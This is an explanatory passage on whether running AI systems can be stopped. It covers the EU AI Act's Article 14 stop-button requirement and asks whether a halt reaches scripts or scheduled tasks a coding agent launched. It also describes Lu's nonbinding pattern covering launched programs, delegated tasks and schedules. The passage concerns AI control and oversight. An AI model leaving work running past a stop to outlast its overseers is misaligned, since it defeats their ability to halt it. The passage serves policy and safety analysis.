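*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* reports that policy, such as the European Union's AI Act, increasingly requires a way to stop AI systems while they are running. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Most coding agents probably fall outside the high-risk category. Where the article does apply, its effect on a script or scheduled task that the agent launched depends largely on whether "the system" includes that work and whether a state in which the work continues counts as safe.

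For AI testing, Lu cites joint guidance from three US agencies on preparing for and responding to incidents, and Australian guidance on securing test environments. Lu's own pattern explicitly covers launched programs, delegated tasks and schedules, but it is a nonbinding research proposal.
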